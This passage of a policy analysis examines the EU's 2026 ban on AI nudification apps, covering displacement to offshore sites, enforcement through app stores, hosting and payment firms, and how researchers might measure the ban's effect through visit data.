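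A market-wide rule may also make the remaining substitutes more harmful on average, because respectable companies comply and others do not. Suppose a law cuts s from 0.9 to 0.4, but the surviving sites are twice as harmful as the original route, up from 1.2 times. In the earlier example, the net effect would improve from −72 to +180 units, a smaller gain than the fall in s alone would produce.

Much therefore depends on whether governments can act against sites that ignore the law. On the morning the EU's ban began, nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to be offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The first day is too early to judge the law, but Shultz and colleagues had warned in October that most of the harm occurs on small, often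 offshore sites. They recommend requiring hosting companies, domain registrars, payment firms and app stores to check whom they serve, and extending the ban to the misuse of open-weight models.

The Commission has started with the companies it can reach most easily, asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to stop the spread of these apps. Mantzarlis found that the nudifier sites still depend on mainstream firms, including Google and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Losing one supplier was enough to close Mr. Deepfakes. Pressure on such companies can make a site harder to find or take it offline, even if its owner lives beyond the reach of European courts, but it cannot remove a model from someone's own computer.

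The ban could let researchers measure displacement better than anyone has so far. The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026, before the ban applied. If those visits fall in 2027 while visits from elsewhere hold steady, the ban is probably responsible. Researchers would then have to check whether smaller sites had gained the visits the large ones lost, and allow for Europeans who appear to be in another country because they use a VPN.
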